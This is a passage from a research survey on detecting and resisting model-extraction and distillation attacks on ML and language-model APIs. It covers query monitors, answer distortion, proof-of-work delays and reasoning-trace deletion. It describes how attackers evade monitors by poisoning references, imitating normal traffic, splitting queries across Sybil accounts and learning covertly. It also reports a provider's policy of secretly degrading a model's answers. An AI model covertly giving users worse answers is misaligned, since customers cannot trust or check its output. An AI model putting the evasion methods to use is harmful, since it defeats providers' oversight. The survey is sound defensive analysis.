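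Providers may also struggle to measure how often their alarms are correct, because they never learn about some attacks. In *Inference-Layer Security*, Lee (2026) simulated a language-model service in which about 98% of user sessions were benign, then trained a detector on features such as the timing of requests and the number of refusals. The detector's average precision, which summarises the share of correct alarms across all thresholds, was 0.993 when scored with the true labels. It was 0.313 when scored with the delayed and incomplete labels that a safety team would have, because many correct alarms counted as mistakes. The gap between the two scores is more informative than the 0.993 itself, which is a poor guide to performance on real traffic because the same simulation produced the training and test data.

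### When honest traffic changes

In the 14 tests, the honest windows and the reference batches were random samples of the same data set, so honest traffic could not change over time as real traffic does. If a provider launches a coding tool, for example, a tenth of all prompts a month later might be of a kind that hardly appears in the stored reference. If these prompts differ from the old ones as much as the attack prompts did, the detector would respond as it would to a 10% attack share and flag around 94% of honest windows. Longer windows would make this worse, because they also make the detector more sensitive to small, innocent changes.

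*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) applied the MMD test to real conversations from WildChat, treating each IP address as an account and each week's traffic as a window. The reference came from the previous four weeks and the threshold from the previous eight, so both adjusted to gradual change. The threshold was set for a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the actual rate was 11.6%. At that rate, if one window in 1,000 consisted entirely of attack queries, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct.

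This result is better evidence than Liu and colleagues' figure of what a provider should expect from live traffic. It doesn't show that their figure is wrong, because a whole week of chat from a few hundred accounts is a different kind of window, and the number of accounts varied from week to week. Khilar also compared the detectors after adjusting each one's threshold in hindsight to give exactly 1% false alarms. The MMD test then caught 58% of the simulated campaigns that sent maths problems, so it was detecting a real difference, but a threshold set on one week's traffic did not work on the next.

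The obvious remedy is to update the reference regularly, but an attack that is already under way then becomes part of it. Liu and colleagues measured the effect by adding attack prompts to the reference before setting the threshold:

| Attack prompts in the reference | Honest windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack prompts flagged | Windows with 10% attack prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
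| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

Pure attack windows still raised an alarm every time. The rest of the table follows from the dilution rule, because the expected MMD² depends on the squared difference between the attack shares in the window and the reference. When both shares are 10%, the attack looks normal. With that reference, a clean window differs by ten percentage points, so the detector flags it about as often as it would flag a 10% attack under a clean reference.

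An attacker could exploit this by starting slowly. When Khilar simulated a campaign that grew over the weeks used for calibration, detection by the study's most robust method (described below) fell from 98% to 32%. Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies of the reference alongside the updated one. After a product launch, a frozen copy would show that traffic had changed, but someone would still have to find out whether new customers or an attacker had caused the change.

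### Attackers who choose prompts to look normal

Liu and colleagues also tested two attackers who knew about the MMD test and selected prompts that resembled benign traffic. The target was a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

| Attacker | Detection at a 5% share | Detection at 10% or more | Accuracy of the copy | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not adapted | 84% | 100% | 76.4% | 78.3% |
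| Penalises a high MMD | 70% | 100% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| Picks prompts nearest to normal traffic | 78% | 100% | 67.1% | 70.9% |

Both attackers became only slightly harder to detect, and their copies were less accurate. Guessing would be right about half the time on this two-answer task, so the adapted copies lost about a third of the original attack's improvement over guessing. These results cover only one task and two fairly simple adaptations, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could do better by paraphrasing prompts or choosing from a larger pool.

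Khilar's experiments suggest that hiding queries hinders extraction less when the attacker's model already has the basic skill. A small language model that had this skill learned only the answer format from the stolen answers, and it learned as much from 100 maths prompts as from 900. Mixing in harmless prompts did not weaken this attack. A weaker model needed to learn more than the format. Its score on a school-maths test rose by 10.4 percentage points after 3,000 prompts chosen without any attempt at disguise, but by only 2.2 points after 3,000 prompts that imitated normal traffic too closely for any of the detectors to catch them reliably.

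The weaker model gained 8.8 points from the first 1,640 queries and 15.9 points from 10,000. Even a detector that raised the alarm after about one of Liu and colleagues' windows would therefore leave the attacker with more than half of the gain from 10,000 queries.

### CAP measures how widely an account's prompts range

CAP, a 2026 defence by Kulkarni, Boenisch and Dziedzic, uses an account's history to adjust the answers it receives rather than to raise an alarm. It protects language models that a company has adapted to a task by prompt tuning, which trains a short set of added inputs without changing the model. CAP tracks how much of the range of possible inputs an account's prompts have covered, and distorts the answers more as that coverage grows. It assumes that a customer with one task should stay within a small part of the range, while someone copying the model has to explore more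 of it.

Liu and colleagues cite the developers' results, in which CAP lowered the copy's accuracy from 86.0–93.6% to 50.9–52.9%, while honest users still got 78.5–88.2%. If honest users would otherwise have had about the same accuracy as the undefended copies, CAP lowered their accuracy by several percentage points.

CAP's poor results in the comparison of detectors don't contradict these figures, because that test used only CAP's coverage measure and distorted no answers. But the results do raise doubts about the reasoning behind CAP. Liu and colleagues detected 28.6% of pure attack windows when they counted only the deviations that the original method treats as suspicious, and all of them when they counted deviations in both directions. So in most of the tests, the attacker's prompts seem to have covered a narrower range than the customers'. An attacker who wants only a model's medical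 knowledge doesn't need to explore anything else, so CAP would presumably distort this attacker's answers less than those of a customer with varied interests.

### Looking for groups of accounts

A window that mixes many customers has another drawback, which is that an alarm doesn't show who sent the attack prompts. Khilar's own detector looks for the accounts responsible. It summarises the topics of each account's prompts over a week as a list of numbers and subtracts what is normal for recent traffic. The remainder, y, describes how the account deviates from the average customer. For each pair of accounts a and b, the detector then calculates:

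similarity = (y_a · y_b) / (‖y_a‖ ‖y_b‖)

The similarity between two accounts is close to 1 if both deviate from usual traffic in the same direction, however far. Suppose two accounts both send far more maths than usual. If each makes half of its prompts harmless, the deviations become about half as long but still point the same way, so the similarity hardly changes. The detector picks out the group of accounts that are most alike and compares how concentrated the group's prompts are on broad topics with how concentrated those of groups in past weeks were.

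Khilar fixed the detector's design and then tested it on 17 later weeks. The detector flagged every week in which 50 colluding accounts sent maths problems, and 57% of the weeks in which half of their prompts were ordinary. It also flagged between 1% and 2% of weeks without an attack, about twice the intended rate. However, the colluders made up a large part of the traffic, since each window held between 64 and 252 accounts. In separate tests where colluders made up at most 2.5% of accounts, none of Khilar's detectors achieved useful detection with a low false alarm rate.

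The detector also can't tell extraction from legitimate use that looks the same. It raised an alarm every week when a simulated customer ran a standard maths test on the model from ten accounts, as a company might do when comparing models before buying one.

Timing offers a way to find related accounts without reading any prompts. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, uses only the time when each request arrives and the time when its answer is complete. If eight programs share 40 accounts and each sends a new request as soon as it has an answer, about eight accounts are busy at any moment, although which eight keeps changing. The occupancy ratio measures this:

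R = Var(N) / Σ Var(Xᵢ)

Xᵢ is the number of requests that account i has in progress, and N is the total for the group. Suppose 40 unrelated customers are each busy a fifth of the time, with one request at a time. Each customer's count has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the variances add up to 6.4. Because the customers are unrelated, the total also has a variance of 6.4, and R is 1. For the eight programs, the total stays at about eight and hardly varies, so R is close to 0.

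The method is most useful after another detector has found part of a campaign. Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts and up to 20 minutes of traffic, it ranked the remaining accounts above unrelated ones 92% to 100% of the time for several common ways of sharing work. Without that starting point, it failed to find simulated campaigns in real traffic. Attackers can also evade detection by tying each program to one account, though this cut their throughput to 55% to 61% when they had few programs and strict limits on each account. A legitimate company may also spread one queue of jobs over its own accounts, so a low ratio shows that accounts share software but not what they use it for.

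## Responses to suspected extraction and their costs

Detectors flag some honest customers, so a provider has to consider how each response would affect them as well as attackers. The mildest response is to return less detail. Harsher ones are to return wrong answers, slow down the customer's queries or close the account.

### Coarser answers

In *ES Attack*, Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2020) tested their own extraction attack, which uses synthetic queries, against two defences that reduce the detail in the API's responses. The first rounded every score to two decimals. The second returned only the top class and its score, so the attacker spread the remaining probability evenly over the other classes. The table gives the accuracy of the substitute model.

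| Target's task | All scores | Scores rounded to two decimals | Top class and its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 93.19% | 92.58% | 88.76% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.79% | 80.31% | 69.64% |
| Digits (MNIST) | 92.03% | 96.69% | 95.43% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 90.37% | 90.03% | 91.11% |

Rounding made almost no difference. The MNIST substitute improved by nearly five points, probably because of variation between runs, so changes of half a point are not informative. Only the 11-point drop on CIFAR-10 clearly exceeds that variation. On the two simplest tasks, substitutes were still more than 80% accurate when the API rounded its scores to zeros and ones.

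This attack is a severe test of rounding, because an attacker with enough answers needs little detail in each. It took around 750 million queries on CIFAR-10, which would cost $187,500 at the Amazon prices that Yuan and colleagues quote. But rounding also does little against the three-query attack on a logistic regression. When the probabilities are rounded to 0.73 and 0.12, the attacker gets weights of 0.995 and −1.992 instead of 1 and −2, and the copy gives almost the same labels. Rounding to one decimal would yield 0.85 and −2.20, which makes the copy noticeably worse. However, honest customers could then no longer tell 96% confidence from certainty.

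Returning only the top class hurts honest customers more, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. A clinic that sees "harmless mole, 55%" does not learn whether the model assigned the other 45% to melanoma or to another harmless condition.

### Wrong answers for unusual queries

In *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, Kariyappa and Qureshi propose giving wrong answers to queries that look unusual. The provider runs two models. One is the target f. The other is a misinformation model f̂, which the provider trains to give the correct class as little probability as possible. The API returns a mixture of their scores:

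y′ = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · f̂(x), with α = 1 / (1 + e^(ν(y_max − τ)))

Here y_max is the target's top score for the query, τ is a threshold, and ν sets how abruptly the answer changes from right to wrong. As the target's confidence falls, α rises and the customer gets more misinformation.

The change is gradual in principle, but Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000, which makes it almost abrupt. If τ is 0.80, a photograph with a top score of 0.81 has an α of 0.00005, so the customer gets the true answer. At 0.79, α is 0.99995 and the customer gets the false one.

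Raising τ misleads attackers more often but also catches more honest queries. In one test, the attacker sent 50,000 ImageNet photographs to a model that recognises 17 kinds of flower with 98.2% accuracy. At a setting that lowered the target's accuracy to about 91%, the attacker's substitute reached only 14.3%, compared with about 6% for guessing. Prediction Poisoning, an earlier defence that distorts every answer, left the substitute at 63.6% for the same loss of accuracy. Kariyappa and Qureshi attribute this to the distorted answers still resembling the true ones. Even at settings that made the target useless to honest customers, the substitute was still right about half the time under Prediction Poisoning.

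Adaptive Misinformation did about as well as Prediction Poisoning, or slightly better, against attackers who modify seed images and use only the labels. Adaptive Misinformation less than doubles the computation per query.

How much accuracy honest customers lose depends heavily on the setting. Kariyappa and Qureshi report that the defence can cut a substitute's accuracy by up to 40% while lowering accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%. In the flower experiment, however, honest users' accuracy fell from 98.2% to 91%, which means that roughly 7 to 9 of every 100 honest queries got a deliberately false answer. The defence gives false answers for the images that the target finds hardest, so a customer with an unusual scanner could get many more. The experiments took their honest images from the target's own data sets, so the results don't show how many.

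An attacker might try to spot the false answers by their lower confidence. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest adjusting the scores so that true and false answers look equally confident, but this would also remove the only warning honest customers have that an answer may be false.

### Correct answers that take work to read

Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, leave the answers correct but make customers' computers work for them. The work grows when an account's queries reveal more than an ordinary customer's would. For each batch of queries, the provider takes these steps:

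1. **Estimate what the queries reveal.** The provider has trained up to 250 "teacher" models on its training data, and they vote on each query's label. A query costs little if the teachers agree and more if they disagree.
2. **Compare the account with a typical one.** The provider adds the new cost to the account's total. It then finds the gap x between this total and the total expected of an honest customer after the same number of queries.
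3. **Set the difficulty.** The puzzle should take a time proportional to aˣ. With the chosen a of 1.0075, the time doubles for every 93 units of gap.
4. **Send the puzzle.** The client receives a string of characters and must find an ending for it such that a hash function, which turns any text into apparently random bits, gives a result starting with k zeros. This takes 2ᵏ guesses on average, while the provider can check the solution with a single calculation.

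The cost in the first step comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much an answer reveals about the data behind it. The method adds random noise of size σ to the votes and asks how likely the noise is to change the winner:

P(different winner) ≈ ½ Σ erfc((n* − nᵢ) / 2σ)

The winning class has n* votes and each other class i has nᵢ. The function erfc is 1 at 0 and falls quickly towards 0 as its input grows. With 250 teachers and a σ of 10, a vote of 240 to 10 gives a probability of practically zero, while 130 to 120 gives 24%.

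The table shows how long the queries took with and without the puzzles, and how accurate a model trained on the answers was.

| Target | Queries sent | Number | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Honest customer's digits | 10,000 | 74 s | 84 s | 98.4% |
| MNIST | ImageNet photographs | 10,000 | 74 s | 5.9 hours | 98.7% |
| MNIST | Digits, with extra unlabelled digits for training | 8,000 | 59 s | 67 s | 99.5% |
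| CIFAR-10 | Honest customer's photographs | 9,000 | 148 s | 182 s | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 photographs | 30,000 | 494 s | 23.9 hours | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Similar photographs, with extra unlabelled ones | 8,000 | 132 s | 163 s | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Synthetic images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

The puzzles made honest customers wait 14% longer on MNIST and 23% longer on CIFAR-10, while the attacker with ImageNet photographs waited 289 times as long. But that attacker still needed only a day of work on an ordinary computer to get a model with 87.8% accuracy. Attackers with suitable images were barely slowed and made the best copies. On MNIST, even the answers to an honest customer's queries were enough to train a copy with 98.4% accuracy. The puzzles therefore delay users more for sending unusual data than for extracting the model.

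The measured delays are also far shorter than the formula implies. For the ImageNet attacker on MNIST, the gap would double the delay about 29 times, making it several hundred million times as long, so the experiments presumably capped the difficulty.

Because the difficulty grows exponentially with an account's total, splitting an attack over several accounts greatly reduces the work required. A gap of 930 units in one account multiplies the work by about 1,000, but ten accounts with gaps of 93 each only double it. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the difficulty for each query separately to prevent this, but leave the idea for future work.

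A wrongly flagged customer still gets the right answer, but later. At the MNIST attacker's rate, each query would take about two seconds instead of 7 milliseconds. A clinic that sends 50 scans a day would hardly notice, but a service that analyses live video would stop working. The delay is longer on slower computers, and solving the puzzles uses energy that serves no other purpose. The honest customers in the experiments sent images similar to the training data. Honest customers who send unusual images would probably face delays closer to the attackers', because the provider measures their queries in the same way.

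### Altered, poisoned and shortened text

A language model's main product is text, so a provider has no scores to round and must change or withhold some of the text itself. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine ways of doing this. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, an open model that stood in for a commercial one. The attacker trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts (3,000 on maths, 3,000 on programming and 4,000 on general tasks).

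Jiang tested the resulting student on 500 competition maths problems (MATH-500), 164 programming tasks (HumanEval+) and 80 conversations that another model scored from 1 to 10 (MT-Bench). The last column of the table shows the teacher's own maths score after each defence, which is the accuracy an honest customer would get.

| Change to the teacher's answers | Student, maths | Student, code | Student, conversation | Teacher, maths |
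|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 78.4% |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 78.4% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72.2% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 75.4% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 68.4% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60.0% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |
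| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68.2% |
| Cut off at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 75.2% |

Only removing the reasoning had a large effect on the student, and only in maths. Most of the other differences are small enough to be chance. For example, the gap between 91.5% and 93.9% on code is four problems. Paraphrasing had the worst trade-off, because it did not hinder the student but introduced errors into the teacher's code, cutting its score from 98.8% to between 87% and 90%. Replacing 30% of the answers with wrong ones lowered the maths score by 18 points for honest customers and by about one point for the student.

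These results don't quite establish that the other eight defences are useless, because none of the ten experiments measured the student's performance before it learned from the teacher. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was already a capable model, and if it gained little from the teacher's answers, a defence had little improvement to prevent. Jiang also warns that the teacher and student come from the same model family, which may make copying easier.

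The one success is puzzling too, because the teacher's score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. Deleting the working after the teacher has reached an answer should not change how often the final answer is right. The filter probably lost or garbled many final answers, in which case the student was learning partly from broken text. A cleaner filter might harm honest customers much less, but it might also protect the model less. Jiang notes that an attacker could partly make up for the missing reasoning by having the student produce its own.

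Commercial providers restrict access to reasoning. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic's restrictions cut the amount of reasoning text that distillers extract from its Claude models by a factor of 10 to 100. This figure does not measure how much worse the distillers' models became.

### Deleting the turning points in a model's reasoning

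Some customers want to read the model's reasoning because it helps them check the answer. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman et al., 2026) proposes TraceGuard, which keeps the whole final answer and most of the reasoning but deletes sentences in which the model plans its next step or expresses doubt about the previous one. Earlier research found that these sentences have an outsized influence on a model's answer. Finding them precisely takes a lot of computation, so TraceGuard looks for sentences that begin with words such as "Wait", "Alright" and "Hmm".

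If a model writes, "6 × 7 = 48. Wait, I made a mistake. 6 × 7 = 42," TraceGuard deletes the middle sentence. A student model is then trained on two contradictory steps and does not learn to stop and check.

The teacher in the experiments was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the students were small models from the Llama and Gemma families. Hartman and colleagues tested them on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

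| Most sentences deleted per text | MATH, Llama 3.2 3B | MATH, Gemma 3 1B | MMLU, Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU, Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.89% | 20.13% | 49.20% | 36.96% |
| 10 | 18.24% | 18.15% | 49.05% | 36.15% |
| 20 | 16.85% | 16.60% | 45.30% | 33.20% |
| 50 | 15.75% | 15.81% | 38.20% | 31.65% |

With up to 50 deletions, the larger Llama lost about a quarter of its maths score and 11 points on MMLU. These reductions are useful but don't prevent copying, and they required removing 35% of the text on MATH and 27.5% on MMLU. The students were also weak to begin with, so the results may not apply to an attacker with a strong model.

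TraceGuard compares well with antidistillation sampling, an older method that changes the teacher's word choices throughout its reasoning to make the reasoning worse training material. At one setting, the older method lowered the maths score of the student, the larger Llama, to 15.5%, but it also lowered the teacher's score from 66.9% to 53.7%. TraceGuard lowered the student's score to 15.75% and left the teacher's at 66.9%, because it does not change the teacher's answer.

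Hartman and colleagues also want the edits to be hard to notice, so that attackers don't filter out the altered texts. On a measure of difference in meaning, TraceGuard's texts differed from the originals by 0.20 to 0.27, and the older method's by 0.51 to 0.61. But by perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to another model, texts with up to 20 or 50 deletions were further from normal than any of the older method's. None of the measures counts how often sentences begin with "Wait", an obvious thing to check. Hartman and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if the teacher does not use such words.

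They argue that the deleted sentences add little to the substance of a solution. This is true of the calculation, but the sentences also show where the model had doubts, and a customer who reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust an answer would particularly want to know that.

### When the customer cannot tell

Adaptive Misinformation and TraceGuard both work best if nobody notices them, but honest customers won't notice them either and will act on answers that the provider has deliberately made worse.

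Anthropic faced this objection in June 2026 over Claude Fable 5. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the model's documentation, which stated that the company would make the model less effective on requests about developing frontier language models, for instance by modifying prompts, without telling the user. Ready, who trains ranking models for a small travel app, objected that he could no longer tell whether a bad answer meant that the model was confused, his problem was unsolvable, or a hidden restriction had applied.

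The hidden limits did not cover suspected distillation, for which the documentation described visible safeguards. WinBuzzer (2026) nevertheless said the later change applied to distillation requests. The episode is still good evidence of how customers react to secretly degraded answers. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026), but anyone who gets a bad answer on a related subject may come to share Ready's doubt, so the loss of trust can spread much further than the restriction. Within days, Anthropic agreed to make the limits visible and apologised for what it called "the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* quotes the statement (Willison, 2026).

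Keeping the response to extraction secret does have advantages. Attackers who are refused learn that the provider has noticed them, and they keep every correct answer they have already collected. Wrong answers that go unnoticed can ruin the copied model, as D-ADD's random answers did.

However, attackers are better placed than honest customers to discover that answers have been secretly corrupted. They are collecting training data, so they have good reason to check its quality. Jiang expects them to test answers with mathematical software or by running the code, and to discard the wrong ones. Many honest customers pay for a model precisely because they can't check the answers themselves, so secret corruption harms these customers most and is least effective against careful attackers.

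False alarms make this worse. If one in every 1,000 windows were an attack, a provider that used Liu and colleagues' detector and answered every alarm with misinformation would mislead about three honest customers for each attacker. This might be tolerable for a model that sorts film reviews but is very hard to defend for one that classifies skin lesions, where a single false answer could delay treatment.

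Visible responses avoid the deception but also have drawbacks. Anthropic chose to have a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer flagged requests and to tell the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's argument that this is far better for the customer than a refusal. Using a less capable model also gives an attacker less to copy. But a provider that shows its restrictions may have to refuse more queries, a possibility that Anthropic accepted, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic apologizes for invisible Claude Fable guardrails*.

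The most severe response is to close the account, which Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists as the company's way of cutting off confirmed misuse. A wrongly banned customer loses the whole service but can appeal or find another supplier, while a customer who unknowingly receives false answers has no reason to do either.

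## Limits shared by all query detectors

Closing an account protects a model only if the detector identifies the right account before the attacker has enough answers. Better features and thresholds make this more likely, but some obstacles affect every detector that works from customers' queries.

### When attack queries look like honest ones

As Atli and colleagues point out, a content-based detector can't flag an attacker's queries more often than customers' queries if both follow the same distribution. A detector that stores queries can also compare them with each other, so the attacker also has to match how a customer's queries are related. A birdwatcher might send ten pictures of one bird, while ten random pictures from a collection would show ten different birds.

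The argument assumes that the attacker has a large supply of unlabelled data very close to the target's training data. Atli and colleagues consider this realistic because public data sets, search engines and data vendors cover almost any subject. Their reasoning is convincing for birds or film reviews, but less so for retina scans or bank transactions, which are much harder to obtain. Data on the right subject may also differ detectably from the training data. The SAME detector, for example, could distinguish the target's handwritten digits from those in a related collection.

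An attacker who resells access to the model can pass on real users' requests and keep the answers, without having to collect any inputs. Khilar points out that these requests may follow the same distribution as ordinary traffic, in which case no monitor with access only to queries can tell the two apart.

The attacker doesn't have to resemble the average customer either. Honest users sometimes act alike, as when a homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same maths problems. Suppose a group like this appears in a share π of weeks and its queries follow the same distribution as the attacker's. The detector will react to the students as it would to the attack, so its false positive rate is at least π times its true positive rate. If the provider accepts a false positive rate of at most α, then:

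true positive rate ≤ α / π

If the students appear one week in ten and the provider accepts a 1% false alarm rate, the detector can catch the attack in at most 10% of weeks. If they appear less often than one week in 100, the formula sets no limit.

An attacker who imitates normal queries imperfectly delays detection but does not prevent it. If weekly scores are independent, the best possible test takes about ln(1/α) / D weeks on average to detect the attack, where α is the allowed false-alarm probability and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the score distributions with and without the attack. With an α of 1% and a D of 0.5, that is about nine weeks. An attacker who halves D extends this to about 18 weeks.

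Imitating ordinary traffic also wastes queries. In the chat logs that Khilar studied, 1.48% of ordinary prompts were of the kind the attacker wanted. An attacker who sent 19,680 prompts over 12 weeks in the usual mixture would get about 291 useful answers. Tilting the mixture slightly could yield about 51 more before the best test would probably detect it. The number of extra answers grows only with the square root of the number of prompts, so four times as many prompts would allow twice as many extras. The calculation assumes that the provider knows which accounts to watch, so a real attacker could do better. When Khilar trained a small model on the answers, campaigns that evaded every detector gave it at most 42% of the improvement from an undisguised campaign.

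### Dividing an attack among accounts

An attacker whose queries do look unusual can spread them over many accounts, called Sybil accounts. If a detector raises an alarm after n queries from one account and the attack needs N queries, the attacker needs about N/n accounts. An attack of 50,000 queries therefore needs about 1,000 accounts if the alarm comes after 50 queries, but only about 34 if it comes after 1,500.

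The cost of spreading queries across accounts depends on how hard it is to open an account. Suppose each query costs a hundredth of a cent, so 50,000 queries cost $5. If an account needs only an email address that costs one cent, 1,000 accounts add $10. If the provider checks company records and a convincing false identity costs $50, they add $50,000. In this example, the identity check raises the attacker's cost far more than a better detector would, since an alarm after 25 queries per account instead of 50 only doubles the number of accounts needed.

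Atli and colleagues consider charging every customer upfront for more than 100,000 queries. At the same price per query, each account would cost at least $10, so an attacker with 1,000 accounts would pay at least $10,000 for answers that would otherwise cost $5. But an honest customer who needs 200 queries would also pay at least $10, instead of two cents. They object that this excludes people who can't afford it, and that identity checks and rate limits also make the service less useful. A rate limit mainly slows the attacker down. At ten queries per account per day, the same attacker would finish in five days.

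If the provider can link the attacker's accounts into groups of k and count each group's queries together, the attacker gets only n queries per group and needs k · N/n accounts. With groups of ten, the attacker needs 10,000 accounts instead of 1,000. FDINet's collusion test and Khilar's timing method are both designed to detect such links.

A content alarm can provide a starting point for finding a campaign's accounts. When Khilar's first version of the cross-account monitor raised an alarm, 94% to 100% of the accounts it named belonged to the campaign, but it named only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. In another test, a search that started from 30% of a campaign's accounts found 96% to 100% of them by comparing queries. That search used a threshold set in hindsight and knew how many accounts to look for, so a provider should expect to find a smaller share.

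A very large group of accounts could also give itself away by its size. Suppose the attacker's accounts pose as typical maths users, who make up a share q of all A accounts. Khilar calculates that over w weeks, even a monitor that correctly identifies every maths user needs more than about K* extra ones to detect the campaign:

K* = √( 2Aq · ln(1/α) / (w(1 − q)) )

With 100,000 accounts, 0.25% of them maths users, 12 weeks and an α of 1%, K* is about 14. The number of maths users would normally be 250 and would vary by chance by about 16 from week to week. This ideal monitor would easily detect an extra 1,000. Real monitors are much weaker. Khilar's failed when colluders made up 2.5% of accounts, and 50 colluders among 100,000 accounts would make up only 0.05%.

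The account sum doesn't apply to detectors that judge each query alone. *FlowGuard* (2026) proposes one for systems that detect intrusions in energy networks, and this detector estimates how likely each query would be in normal traffic. The experiments test the effect of splitting an attack by sending the same number of queries from one client and from 100, but the attackers have no data and must invent their queries. An attacker with suitable natural data and many accounts would be hard for either per-query or per-account detectors to catch, because the queries would look normal and each account would send few of them.

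### How few queries an attack can need

The account sum also depends on N, which can be very small. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, relate N to active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to get labels for. In one version, called query synthesis, the learner can invent the examples. An API attacker can too, so any query-synthesis algorithm that learns a type of model from q labels is also an extraction attack with q queries.

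Suppose a lender's model approves every applicant whose income is above a secret cut-off between 0 and 100,000. An attacker who queries random incomes needs on the order of 1,000 queries to find the cut-off to within 100. An attacker who always queries the middle of the remaining range needs only ten.

The saving also appears in models with more inputs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied a linear classifier with 64 features almost exactly through an API that returned only labels, using 900 queries that cost nine cents. An alarm after 50 queries per account would have forced the attacker to use 18 accounts. When the API gave the wrong label 40% of the time, an attack designed for such errors took 36,546 queries and cost $3.65. That would require about 730 accounts, but honest customers would have little use for a yes-or-no service that was wrong so often.

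Learning theory gives rough lower bounds for the hardest cases:

- with random examples, about d(ν + ε) / ε² labels;
- with chosen examples, about dν² / ε² labels.

Here ν is the target's error rate and ε is the additional error the attacker will accept. The VC dimension d is the largest number of inputs that this type of model can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier like the one above, d is 64. If the target is wrong 5% of the time and the attacker accepts one percentage point more, the bounds are about 38,400 and 1,600 labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Neither is a safe quota, because both assume the data least favourable to the attacker, and extracting a particular model may take far fewer queries.

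Attackers need more queries when they use random examples than when they choose them, which is a good argument for query detection. Efficient queries often cluster near the points where the label changes, and a detector may recognise that pattern. In the lender's case, an attacker forced to send incomes like those of real customers would need about 1,000 queries instead of ten.

Efficient queries can look ordinary. *ActiveThief* (Pal et al., 2020) used active learning to choose queries from public images and texts instead of generating them. It extracted deep classifiers with as little as 10% to 30% of the available samples, and PRADA did not detect the attack.

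### Karchmer's theorem

ActiveThief defeated one detector. In 2023, Karchmer proved a much more general result about observational defences, which try to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. A satisfactory defence has to meet two requirements:

- **Completeness:** honest clients can use the model freely.
- **Soundness:** the defence catches extracting clients and stops them from rebuilding the model.

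Either is easy to achieve alone. A provider that answers everyone has a complete defence, and one that answers nobody has a sound one.

If a defence serves only clients whose queries look like random honest ones, an attacker has to learn the model from random examples. The defence could therefore secure models that are computationally hard to learn this way. Karchmer showed that this reasoning can support a proof of security, but also that no such defence exists for some models.

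The theorem covers models computable by a decision tree whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs. If learning parity with noise is hard, no efficient observational defence for these models can be sound and also meet a basic form of completeness.

In that problem, the secret is a string of bits, such as 1011. Each clue lists some random positions and whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. For positions 1, 2 and 4, the bits are 1, 0 and 1, so the answer is "even". With enough correct clues, anyone could find the secret by solving simple equations. But if some clues are wrong at random, the errors build up as the solver combines equations. Cryptographers assume that no efficient method can overcome this, and they have based encryption schemes on that assumption. Karchmer needs a stronger version, in which even algorithms with far more than polynomial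 time fail. Nobody has proved either version. A fast solution would undermine the theorem, but it wouldn't give providers a working detector.

The proof builds on an idea from *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021). They imagine a biologist, Alice, who wants to learn how a molecule's structure affects its behaviour, but anyone can watch her experiments and see the results. They show that, for some problems, Alice can choose experiments that let her learn the answer while observers learn no more than they would from random experiments. Alice can interpret the results because she knows the private random choices she used to design the experiments.

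In model extraction, the attacker plays Alice and the provider's monitor is the observer. No efficient monitor can distinguish the attacker's queries from random ones, even with extra knowledge about the model. The attacker doesn't need to hide the model from the provider, who already knows it. If honest customers send random queries, a monitor that serves them must serve the attacker too. The attacker can choose all the queries in advance and doesn't need to know which defence the provider uses.

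Covert learning matters only where learning from random examples is hard. Where such learning is easy, observers could learn the model too, and an attacker with natural data would need no special method. The theorem therefore covers cases where honest-looking data alone would not be enough to copy the model, which Atli and colleagues' argument does not cover.

### What the theorem leaves open

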